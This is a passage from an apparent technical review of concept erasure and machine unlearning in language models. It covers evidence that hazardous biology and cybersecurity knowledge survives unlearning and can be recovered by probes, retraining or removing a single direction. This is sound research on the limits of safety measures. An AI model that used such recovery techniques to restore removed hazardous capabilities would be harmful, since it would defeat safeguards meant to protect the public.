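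The Obliviator method trains a series of small networks to transform the representation. Each network is trained to reduce a measure of statistical dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships, and to preserve other information. This brought the accuracy of the nonlinear probes close to chance, but it usually made the representation less useful for another task, such as predicting a person's profession.

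The loss was smaller for representations from Llama and DeepSeek models than for those from BERT or GPT-2. Profession accuracy fell only mildly with DeepSeek when profession labels were available during erasure. Akbari and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the loss comes from how a particular model entangles gender with profession, rather than from a real-world link between the two.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) report a better trade-off without using profession labels. They train an encoder to produce an erased representation, and a decoder to rebuild the original from that representation plus the concept's value. Since the decoder receives the concept separately, the erased representation doesn't have to contain it. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the erased representation is independent of the concept,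 then the encoder has removed only the concept.

That proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything worth keeping, but gender is not independent of profession in real biographies. Simai and colleagues also note that training on limited data may never reach the ideal conditions. Belrose and colleagues had conjectured that no practical method could protect against every nonlinear decoder without damaging other information, unless the researcher knew in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could hold the concept in encrypted form. The new results do not settle the conjecture, because they cover only particular probes.

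Nonlinear erasure is also less useful for studying a model's own computation. Obliviator outputs a new representation that the model's later layers were not trained to use, so its tests rely on newly trained classifiers. LEACE makes a small change within the original space, so researchers can run the rest of the model on the result.

### When later layers restore the concept

The later layers are nonlinear, so they can turn what linear erasure leaves behind into something a linear probe can read. In the example with equal averages, two ReLU neurons are enough. One computes ReLU(h₁), the other computes ReLU(−h₁), and their sum is the absolute value of h₁. That sum averages 2.4 for French texts and 0.8 for others, so the class averages differ again after a single layer.

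Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT can recover an erased property by erasing the broad part of speech from one layer and training new probes on every later layer. When they erased it from one of the first seven layers, the later probes lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. When they erased it from a later layer, the probes lost 17 to 46 points. This may be because an early erasure leaves more layers to work out the part of speech again from the word itself. When the researchers hid the word and erased the property from layer 2, the later probes reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, compared with 32% from always guessing the most common tag.

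Recovery was even faster in an astronomy model. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) used LEACE on the output of a transformer's first block to erase information about how spread out a galaxy looks. A linear probe's R² for this property fell from 0.903 to 0, but returned to 0.909 after the next block's attention step, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model.

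The restored feature did not fully replace the original. After the erasure, the model's final representation predicted redshift, a measure related to a galaxy's distance, less accurately, and R² fell from 0.918 to 0.865. A control edit fitted to shuffled labels lowered R² by only 0.011. A probe in a later layer can therefore score almost as well as before even though the erasure has impaired the model's use of the feature.

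Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to the input of every block to prevent recovery. They fitted the edits in order, each on activations that earlier edits had changed, because edits fitted to the intact model might miss what later layers restore. Erasing part of speech this way raised the loss of LLaMA-7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no visible effect. SAL, a less precise linear eraser, raised the loss to 3.24, and much of that increase must have come from losing other information.

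Even LEACE may have removed more than part of speech in some models. In the two largest Pythia models, the loss rose above 3 bits per byte, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting each token by its overall frequency alone.

### The price of removing one of two overlapping features

A more precise eraser cannot avoid damage if the features themselves overlap. Let A and B have directions u and v of length 1, with dot product ρ. To remove B, a linear edit must send v to zero, and to keep A exactly, it must leave u unchanged. The part of u at right angles to v is u − ρv, which has length √(1 − ρ²). Because the edit deletes v, it sends this shorter vector to u, which has length 1. It therefore has to stretch some activations by a factor of at least

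1/√(1 − ρ²).

Samanta and colleagues prove this bound and show that an edit can achieve it. The table compares such an edit with an ordinary projection, which removes B's direction without stretching anything.

| Overlap ρ | Length of A after an ordinary projection | Stretching needed to keep A exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 7.09 |
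| 1 | 0 | Impossible |

Stretching also enlarges any noise in the same direction. At ρ = 0.9, an edit that completely removes B without stretching anything must change A's contribution by at least 56% of its length. The sign of ρ makes no difference, so exactly opposite directions are as inseparable as identical ones.

An edit can damage other features even when it preserves A perfectly. In the earlier two-neuron example, the French, question and legal directions add up to zero. An edit that deletes question and keeps French at (1, 0) therefore moves legal to (−1, 0). French and legal now point in opposite directions and cancel, so a French legal text looks the same as a text with neither feature.

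Samanta and colleagues measured the damage in 30 of their small autoencoders, where A and B point in opposite directions. They applied different edits to the same networks and tested each edit on the same inputs.

| Edit | AUROC of B's output | Average squared error on A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Ordinary projection along B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
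| Training to suppress B's output | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

LEACE reduced B to chance, but it also raised the error on A above about 0.041, the error from always outputting 0, so the network could no longer detect A either. This is consistent with LEACE's guarantee, which is to change the activations as little as possible on average, not to preserve any particular feature. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a variant called SPLINCE that preserves the covariance between the activations and a chosen task. SPLINCE could not preserve A here because A and B covary with the activations along the same line. Training to suppress B preserved A only because it left B in the activations.

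In these networks, linear erasure should also prevent nonlinear decoders from recovering B. B only adds a multiple of one fixed vector and occurs independently of the other features, so once the edit removes that vector exactly, the activations no longer depend on B. In a language model, a concept may also change how widely the activations vary, or occur together with other features that remain, and either can leave information that a nonlinear probe can read.

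## Whether unlearned knowledge stays in a language model

Concept erasure edits a model's activations, while unlearning changes its weights. A researcher first chooses a forget set, which contains the knowledge to remove, and a retain set of other material that the model should still know. Ideally, the result would behave like a model that had never trained on the forget set. Training a large model again from scratch costs too much, so most methods briefly continue training the existing one to minimize

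L_forget + λ L_retain

where L_retain is usually the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set and λ sets its weight. The methods differ mainly in L_forget.

If an unlearned answer later reappears, the model may have been computing it all along without outputting it. The fact may also have partly survived, spread over many neurons that training had weakened. Or the test that brought the answer back may have supplied it.

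### What the main methods change

Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the forget set. The ordinary loss for an answer with probability p is −log p, which has no upper limit, so training keeps pushing log p down equally hard no matter how unlikely the answer already is. This can damage much of the rest of the model, so researchers usually add a retain term.

Unlearning can make an answer unlikely without removing the fact. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* gives the example of "The capital of France is Paris". A model can become less likely to output "Paris" by losing the concept of a capital, or the pattern that a noun often follows "is". Unlearning the sentence about France weakened "The capital of Italy is Rome" about 75% as strongly.

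Preference-style methods compare the model with its earlier self or with a preferred reply. Negative preference optimization (NPO) minimizes

(2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p₀ is the answer's probability in the original model and β is a constant. At first, this pushes log p down as hard as gradient ascent does. With β = 1, the push falls to 2% of its initial strength once the answer is a hundred times less likely. SimNPO is a variant that doesn't need the original model. DPO, the method that made GPT-2 less toxic in the earlier example, can teach a model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer. None of these losses depends on the hidden states except through the output, so training can succeed by changing only how the model uses a fact.

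At chosen layers, RMU pushes the hidden activations for forget-set text toward a random target and tries to keep those for other text unchanged. Later layers then can't use the forget-set activations. But the weights that held the fact may remain, and the disruption only happens if the model treats the input as forget-set text. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi, 2024), an informal study of RMU's internals, concluded that the method's effect is mostly superficial.

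Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort unlearning methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge or only to suppress its effects. A method that aims to remove knowledge can still only suppress it, so we have to test what each method actually does.

### How an output layer can hide an answer

Suppose a model must choose between the years 2004 and 2005. Its last hidden state contains two numbers, x and s, where s is 1 if the right answer is 2005 and −1 if it is 2004. The output layer gives 2005 a score of x + s and 2004 a score of x − s. When s = 1, the scores differ by 2, so 2005 gets a probability of 88%.

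If unlearning changes the second score to x + s as well, each year always gets 50%, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. The output then contains no information about the answer, but s has not changed, and a new output layer could read it perfectly.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove a general version of this. Take a direction v of length 1 in the last hidden state. A step along v changes the score of every token, and ε is half the gap between the largest and smallest of these changes. In the example, v is the direction of s, and unlearning lowers ε from 1 to 0. Let μ be the average position along v for each value of the sensitive content, and let τ² be the variance of the noise around that average. Then

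information in the hidden state ≥ ½ ln(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

information in the output, given the prompt ≤ ε² Var(μ)

Information here means mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. N(μ) is the entropy power, which equals the variance if μ is normally distributed. If μ has a variance of 9, τ² is 1 and ε is 0.01, the hidden state contains at least 1.15 nats of information about the sensitive content, and the output contains at most 0.0009. The bound for the hidden state does not involve the output layer, so changing that layer cannot erase anything from the hidden state.

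The theorem describes an idealized model with normally distributed noise that is independent of the prompt, but a transformer normally computes the same hidden state every time for the same prompt. N(μ) is also 0 when there are only a few possible answers, as with the two years, so the first bound guarantees nothing even though s is plainly readable. The argument about score differences needs neither assumption, but it only shows that an output layer can hide an answer, not that unlearning usually works this way.

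### Training new output layers on the hidden states

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested whether knowledge remains in models after unlearning by training a new output layer, called a generative probe, for each layer of the model. Each probe starts as a copy of the model's own output layer and learns to predict the tokens of forget-set answers from the hidden states at its layer, while the model stays fixed. The researchers trained the probes on 80% of the forget set and tested them on the other 20%.

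| Benchmark | What the model should forget | What the probes found |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about 20 invented authors | More right answers in the hidden states than in the output, for almost all methods |
| MUSE-News | News articles and the facts in them | Much of the articles' wording at several layers, and more facts in the final layers than in the output |
| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous biological knowledge | Substantial knowledge, even with three methods whose outputs revealed almost none |

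The correct answer to one MUSE question was 2005. The model unlearned with NPO output 2004, but the probe on layer 28, three layers before the last, produced 2005. Later layers seem to have suppressed the correct answer, although a single matching year could be chance.

The choice of probe changed the ranking of the methods. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, RMU lowered accuracy to 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while SimNPO left it at 41.6% and NPO at 42.5%. RMU also did well against linear probes that only had to choose among the options, but generative probes recovered more knowledge from the RMU model than from the other two. A model can fail a multiple-choice question because it scores a wrong option highest at one position, and still be able to produce the answer in free text.

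The probes may have learned some of the information they recovered from their own training data. In LLaMA2-7B, the model used for MUSE, a new output layer has about 131 million weights, and it was trained on most of the forget set. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so a random split would put about 16 of them in the training set. From these, a probe could learn an author's country or genre and use it to predict other answers. Running the same probes on a model that never saw the data would show how much they can predict without any knowledge left in the model.

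On MUSE, too, the models still output much of the knowledge after unlearning. Their score for facts was between 38.7 and 53.4, down from 63.7 in the original model. The probes therefore found knowledge beyond what still appeared in the outputs, but this was not the theorem's extreme case, in which the hidden state keeps all the knowledge and the output reveals none.

### Forgetting that retraining can reverse

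Retraining tests the weights as well as the hidden states, since it can repair a computation that no longer reaches the answer. Xu and colleagues classify forgetting by whether brief retraining restores performance on the forget set and whether unlearning also damages performance on the retain set. They tested gradient ascent, NPO, variants of both with retain terms, and a method that trains on random labels. Some models received one unlearning request, and others received a series of up to 100.

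| | Retained knowledge survives | Retained knowledge collapses |
|---|---|---|
| **Retraining restores performance** | Single requests; NPO after six requests | Gradient ascent and random labels after repeated requests, at moderate settings |
| **Retraining fails** | One apparent case | Some models after repeated requests |

In the single-request tests, the forget set consisted of scientific abstracts and program code. Gradient ascent, with an added term to keep the model's predictions on the retain set close to its original ones, lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on the learning rate. Retraining raised it back to about 77%.

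That recovery is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because the researchers retrained on the whole forget set, which gave the model the missing material again. Retraining on retain-set text or on unrelated text also restored performance, but more slowly. The unrelated text cannot have supplied the missing documents, but it could have improved the model's general skill with abstracts or code, which accounts for part of the accuracy on such a forget set.

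Low scores after retraining are just as hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues limited the retraining data to the size of the forget set, so "irreversible" means only that retraining within that limit did not restore the knowledge. If the model has also lost knowledge it was meant to keep, it may be too damaged to express a fact that its weights still partly contain. The result resembles successful removal only when there is little other damage, a case Xu and colleagues call "seemingly irreversible".

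Retraining was the more sensitive test. In models that had collapsed but could recover, adversarial prompts, examples in the prompt and compressing the weights all failed to bring the knowledge back. An unlearning method that withstands these tests may therefore still fail when someone retrains the model.

### Neurons that hold an answer down

Unlearning might weaken the neurons that support an answer, or it might strengthen others that oppose it. To tell these apart, Yang and colleagues, in *Erase or Hide?*, calculated each neuron's influence on the unlearned answer as

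a × ∂p/∂a

where a is the neuron's activation and p is the answer's probability. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and raising it slightly increases p at a rate of 0.05, its influence is 0.1. They count the units inside attention layers as neurons, along with those in MLP blocks.

In most of the models they tested, negative influence grew much more than positive influence shrank. They call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons" and found them mostly in the parts of attention that determine which earlier tokens a position reads from. These neurons resemble the counterweights of Ahmad and colleagues, but here training created or strengthened the opposition. Because influence depends on the rest of the model, the result shows that something is suppressing the answer but not where the fact is stored.

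The hidden states also give evidence that the knowledge remains. Yang and colleagues applied the model's output layer to earlier layers and compared the score of the right answer with that of a random wrong one. After unlearning with gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, the right answer scored higher only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27. Chance would be about 50%. A rate this far below chance means that the layers still distinguish the right answer but usually rank it below the wrong one, as in the small network whose output for B had an AUROC of 0.159.

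Yang and colleagues then retrained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 10% or 30% of the unlearned facts about celebrities and tested it on the rest. Deeb and Roger (2024) had used this design earlier in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* In a separate test, Yang and colleagues retrained the model on unrelated instructions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each method, including SSIUU, their proposed remedy.

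| Method | Retrained on 10% of the facts | Retrained on 30% of the facts | Retrained on unrelated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68 | 73 | 17 |
| Gradient difference | 48 | 55 | 33 |
| DPO | 32 | 47 | 15 |
| NPO | 18 | 19 | 19 |
| RMU | 53 | 76 | 14 |
| SSIUU | 15 | 14 | 13 |

All the scores started at 0, because the test included only questions that the unlearned model got wrong. But each question had three options, so a model that guessed again would get about 33% right. The scores for gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU after retraining on other facts are well above 33%, which is good evidence that the answers were still in the weights. None of the scores after retraining on unrelated instructions exceed 33%, although a Qwen model unlearned with gradient ascent reached 64%, the clearest recovery from such instructions.

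Shone and Dunlap looked for the same kind of hiding in 23 public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. 新智元's Chinese news report *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) gives their figures. On the usual test, in which a model picks a letter from A to D, some of the models scored close to chance. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer, 14 of the 23 ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

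Changing the test in this way involves no training, so it can't have taught the models anything. The wording of a right answer may sometimes make it look more plausible than the others, but guessing alone would put it first only a quarter of the time. In these 14 models, much of the knowledge seems to have still been available when the letter test failed to detect it.

Shone and Dunlap found that unlearning hid the models' answers in two ways. In some models, cybersecurity text acted like a trigger that disrupted the internal computation. The methods that looked best on the letter test worked this way. In models trained with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or a method called TAR, the right answer seemed to emerge partway through the layers and then be outweighed near the output. In these models, a group of neurons that are active on all text had become 3 to 50 times as active, or hundreds of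 times as active with TAR.

Reversing a small part of these changes brought many answers back. In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some suppressed answers rank first again. With two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing one direction from the hidden states raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Restoring neurons could in principle bring back some information from the original model, but removing a direction adds nothing, so the answers it revealed must already have been in the model.

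Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, found a similar effect across languages. They taught models facts about TOFU's invented authors in one language, then made them unlearn some in another. A Qwen model that had learned the facts in German scored 90 on German questions. Unlearning in English lowered this to 49, but in Chinese only to 87. Unlearning mainly changed later layers and left the earlier representations that the languages share largely intact. Adding a single direction, derived from the change in hidden states during unlearning, restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in a Gemma model. One direction is unlikely to contain the separate answers, which suggests they were still in the model, although each forget set covered only two authors.

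Researchers from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts also recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). That figure is a maximum, so typical rates may be lower.

The facts themselves seem to be spread across many neurons. 新智元 reports that for 15 of the 18 facts Shone and Dunlap tested in their companion study, removing the right answer required changing between 44 and 273 neurons. When they intervened on the neurons for who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez. An unlearning method that weakens only some of the neurons for a fact could therefore produce a wrong answer while leaving much of the support for the right one.

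### Methods that report deeper removal

SSIUU, the remedy in the last row of the table on celebrity facts, adds to gradient difference a penalty for changing the influence of neurons that oppose the answer. Training then has to lower the answer's probability mainly by weakening the neurons that support it. At the inner layers of the unlearned model, the right answer scored higher than a random wrong one about half the time, as we would expect if the fact were gone.

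SSIUU's low scores after retraining don't show that none of the knowledge remains. A model that lacked the knowledge and guessed afresh should get about a third of the questions right, but SSIUU stayed near 14%. The influences of its neurons also hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.99 between their values before and after retraining. The model probably kept giving the same wrong answers, which shows that the unlearning is stable. On TOFU, retraining on 10% of the forget set raised SSIUU's score from 18 to 32 and DPO's from 20 to 87.

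Reisizadeh and colleagues propose PARS, which trains against their own generative probes. It minimizes

L_forget + α L_retain − β × (average loss of the best probes)

so the model has to make its hidden states hard to read at several layers as well as changing its output. The next table shows the results on MUSE-News before and after 75 steps of retraining on a small part of the forget set. SAM is a version of NPO designed to resist retraining.

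| Method | Copied text, before | Copied text, after | Facts, before | Facts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

After retraining, PARS scored 35% lower than SAM on copied text and 10% lower on facts. The paper's introduction puts these reductions at 61% and 19%, which its results do not support. Retraining clearly taught some of the models something new, since those unlearned with gradient difference and SimNPO ended up copying more text than the original model did. PARS's advantage may therefore come partly from slowing new learning.

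The gains on TOFU were smaller. PARS lowered the share of right answers from 26.7% to 13.0%, the best result of any method, but retraining raised it to 20.4%, the same as for NPO. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each question, the leakage score was 73.7 for PARS and 84.3 for the original model. RMU scored 96.7, higher than the original model, so this measure probably counts some lucky guesses. On a test for training data, the forgotten text looked far less familiar after PARS than after any other method, with a score of −104.6 against −1.8 for the original model. A model that had never seen the text would probably not score so low, which suggests that PARS partly suppresses the text instead of removing what the model learned from it.

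PARS was tested against retraining, adversarial prompts and repeated sampling, a broader set of tests than most methods get. But it is trained against one kind of probe at chosen layers, and concept erasers trained against one kind of decoder often failed against others.

*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan et al., 2026) describes ERUF, a method for making a model forget a whole person or other entity. ERUF first computes a signature, which is the average activation on prompts about the person minus the average on other prompts. It weakens the hidden state's component along this direction whenever that component is unusually large, then trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, to reproduce the effect. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, indirect and adversarial prompts recovered information about the person 20.15% of the time after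 unlearning, down from 63.89% before. The rate was between 54% and 75% with the four other methods tested.

Mahmood and colleagues also measured the probability of words associated with the person in the first ten tokens of each reply. This probability fell to about 5% of its original level in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. It tripled in a 3-billion-parameter Llama and rose elevenfold in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen, although both models rarely or never mentioned the person's name. The researchers conclude that ERUF hides the knowledge in these models, and they do not present its better results as proof of permanent deletion.

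The evidence for deeper removal is weaker here than for PARS. The measure of associated words is computed from the output probabilities, so it would also be low if the output layer had become insensitive to a direction that still held the facts. The recovery rates come from prompts, and Xu and colleagues found that prompts can fail to recover knowledge that retraining recovers. A LoRA adapter also leaves the original weights unchanged, so they still contain whatever they stored about the person.

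Anthropic researchers avoided this problem by training a model to store its knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language in separate modules. Deleting a module removed the corresponding ability about as well as never training on that material, and the ability was about as hard to restore by retraining. This method only works for topics chosen before training, so it can't remove a fact from a finished model that stores it alongside its other knowledge.

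## Experiments that separate recovery from relearning, recomputation and loss

Suppose a feature disappears from a model's output after ablation or unlearning, and then a new probe detects it or brief retraining restores it. The model may have kept copies of the feature, or part of a code spread over many neurons. The feature may have stayed intact, with only its readout blocked. Another component may have taken over, or later layers may have recomputed the feature from the input. The feature may also have been lost, and the probe or the retrained model may have learned it from scratch.

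These explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | New probe just after the change | Test that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Copies survived | Detects the feature about as well as before | Separate groups of the remaining neurons each detect it, even when similar features are present |
| Part of a distributed code survived | Detects it less well | Errors grow when features that share its neurons are present |
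| Readout blocked | Detects it as well as before | Restoring a threshold or output weight brings back the output, but only on inputs with the feature |
| Another component took over | Fails, but probes on later layers succeed | Holding later components at their normal outputs stops the recovery |
| Later layers recomputed it | Fails, but probes on later layers succeed | Hiding the part of the input that reveals the feature stops the recovery |
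| Probe or retraining taught it | May succeed, but so does a probe on random labels or an untrained network | A model that never had the feature gains it equally fast |
| Usable information lost | Fails, as do probes on later layers | Retraining is no faster than in a model that never had the feature |

A probe on a random subset of neurons can succeed whether those neurons hold copies of a feature or the remains of a distributed code, so the two are hard to tell apart. In the earlier two-neuron example, removing neuron 1 makes French and question look the same if they shared both neurons, but not if both neurons held copies of French. The probe therefore needs to be tested on inputs that contain the other feature (here, question).

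Several explanations can also be true at once. For example, the backup heads in GPT-2 small seem to take over from the name mover heads by recomputing the name from the prompt.

### Why strict information loss is the wrong test

If loss means that no decoder of any kind can recover a feature, language models almost never lose features of the input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. Their theorem covers transformers with smooth activation functions, such as GELU, that start from random weights and train for any finite number of gradient steps.

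The proof uses the squared distance between the hidden states of two prompts, which is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. For any two prompts, some weights produce different states, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of being in the set where the two states are identical, and gradient steps do not move them into it.

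Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none in any of six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. Their algorithm SIPIT rebuilds a prompt from the hidden states at one layer. Given the earlier tokens, it tries candidates for the next one until the model produces the observed state. On GPT-2 small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, in 28 seconds on average.

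A decoder with unlimited power could therefore rebuild the prompt and check whether it is in French. Its success would not show that the network had learned a French feature, because the theorem also covers random weights, so the decoder would work even before training. Most ablations would not prevent this either, because removing a direction makes the states of two prompts identical only if they differ by an exact multiple of that direction.

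*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, a 2026 paper on what hidden states retain, explains that models are invertible only on the vectors that real prompts produce. Those vectors stay distinct, although the models' layers can map other vectors to the same output.

Nikolaou and colleagues' conclusion that information is not missing when a probe fails holds for the prompt but not for facts stored in the weights. The hidden state for "The capital of France is" identifies the question whether or not the weights still store the answer. A decoder could therefore reconstruct the question, look up the answer in an atlas, and be correct even if the model had never been trained on any geography.

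### Usable information and noise

To make the question meaningful, we have to limit the decoder. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a family V of permitted decoders. For a feature Y and activations X, they define the usable information, or V-information, as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss that any decoder in V can reach with the activations, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without them. If V contains every possible decoder, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) is ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues illustrate how usable information differs from mutual information with an encrypted message, which contains everything in the original but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it.

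In the earlier code h = f₁ − f₂, the absolute value of h shows whether exactly one feature is present, but no weighted sum can. If each feature is present half the time, a linear decoder gets 0 bits of usable information about this question, while a decoder that can take absolute values gets the full 1 bit.

If the next layer computes the absolute value, a linear decoder can read the same answer from that layer. Computation can increase usable information, although it can never increase mutual information. A claim that information was lost therefore has to specify both the layer and the decoder.

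*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which counts only the information that the activations add beyond another known variable. For example, if that variable is whether a text mentions France, the measure excludes a probe's ability to detect French from that topic alone.

Limiting the decoder to weighted sums is not enough, because it can multiply a very faint signal by a very large weight. We also need to add noise. Suppose one feature shifts a reading by 1 and another shifts it by only 0.01, with normally distributed noise:

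| Standard deviation of the noise | AUROC, shift of 1 | AUROC, shift of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

With almost no noise, the two features look equally well preserved. The AUROC falls to 0.76 when the noise is as large as the shift, so a noise sweep measures how strongly the layer stores each feature. Similarly, Nikolaou and colleagues guarantee recovery with SIPIT only while the noise is smaller than half the distance between the states of the two closest candidate tokens.

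Whole inputs can be recovered from hidden states even after a lot of noise is added. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added ten levels of noise to hidden states and then searched for an input whose states matched the noisy ones. In the lower layers of BERT and OPT-350m, they recovered texts almost perfectly even when the noisy states had a correlation of only 0.3 with the originals. Reaching that correlation takes noise about three times as large as the variation in the states themselves.

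The proposed explanation is redundancy. In a simulated example, 100 neurons each respond most strongly to a different position along a line. As the position changes, their combined activations trace a curve through a 100-dimensional space. Random noise mostly pushes the activations away from the curve rather than along it, so the nearest point on the curve is often still the right one.

Recovery from GPT-2 was much less accurate, though still above chance. SIPIT recovered GPT-2's prompts exactly, but it used a different search and states without added noise, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the noise. Onoo and colleagues also recovered the input, not any particular feature. To test a feature, the noise sweep should use the same limited decoder as the rest of the experiment.

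### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task from its training examples even if the network doesn't represent the feature. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with random labels. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, the same number as in their part-of-speech task. A probe can predict these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

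| Probe on the early language model ELMo | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task but 21.6 on the random one. If only a probe of this kind can detect a suppressed feature, the result may reflect memorization. One way to check is to test the probe on words outside its training data, where memorized tags are useless.

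The representation, as well as the probe, can contribute to high accuracy on random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argued this after its method reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech tags. A layer that clearly separates individual words makes any labeling of words easier to learn.

The random labels should therefore preserve the shortcut that the probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning would help a model answer directly. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The study then retrained the probes after shuffling the labels among states at the same position. The probes trained on real labels scored higher by an average AUROC of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, so they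 were detecting more than position.

Random labels test the probe, while an untrained network tests whether the feature comes from training at all. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which a careless analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper recommends running the same analysis on B networks with random weights and calculating

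p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

Twenty random networks are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, since the smallest possible p is then 1/21, or 0.048.

Probes at every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none did reliably better than probes on 100 randomly initialized copies of BERT. Even a random network passes along some information about which words a review contains, and words such as "awful" reveal a lot about whether the review is positive.

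A related test on Pythia-160m kept the trained word embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. Linear probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names with an R² of about 0.45 on the embeddings and 0.38 after the last random layer. The trained layers did only slightly better. A probe that detects a feature after an ablation should therefore beat this kind of baseline before we conclude that the remaining layers computed the feature. Sparse autoencoders need the same check, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that common scores for their features do not distinguish trained models from random ones.

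### Separating what an ablation removes from how hard it hits

In Shi and colleagues' survey, which ranks claims about features by strength, a successful probe supports only a weak claim, and the strongest claims require an intervention that changes the model's behavior. But an ablation can impair the model's performance simply by disturbing the network, regardless of what information it removes.

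In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) tested whether the damage from ablating a block in an image classifier comes from losing what the block computed. Replacing a block's output with its average adds a vector to the residual stream, equal to the average output minus the actual one. For comparison, they added the same vector with its entries shuffled, which preserves its size and the place where it enters but destroys its meaning. If the real ablation does more damage than the shuffled one, the extra damage comes from losing what the block computed.

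Removing one block in the main model lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, more than removing any other block, but the shuffled vector lowered it by 1.29 points. The block sits where the network is sensitive to any disturbance, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence of what the block computes. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones, so the test can detect when a block's content matters.

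A shuffled vector can also be too disruptive, because shuffling may move large values into coordinates that are normally small. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, it caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Kousar and Zia therefore also flipped the signs of random coordinates, which leaves the size of every value unchanged. Using only one shuffle can give a misleading estimate. For one block in a third classifier, the estimated effect of content fell from 1.65 points with one shuffle to 0.32 with ten.

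Removing attention blocks one at a time understated their combined effect. Removing all six from the main model reduced performance by 20.58 points, seven times the sum of the separate losses. Giving the blocks in each stage of the network the same shuffle, which kept their disturbances aligned, reduced performance by 7.81 points. Most of the joint damage therefore came from losing content that the blocks could partly replace for one another.

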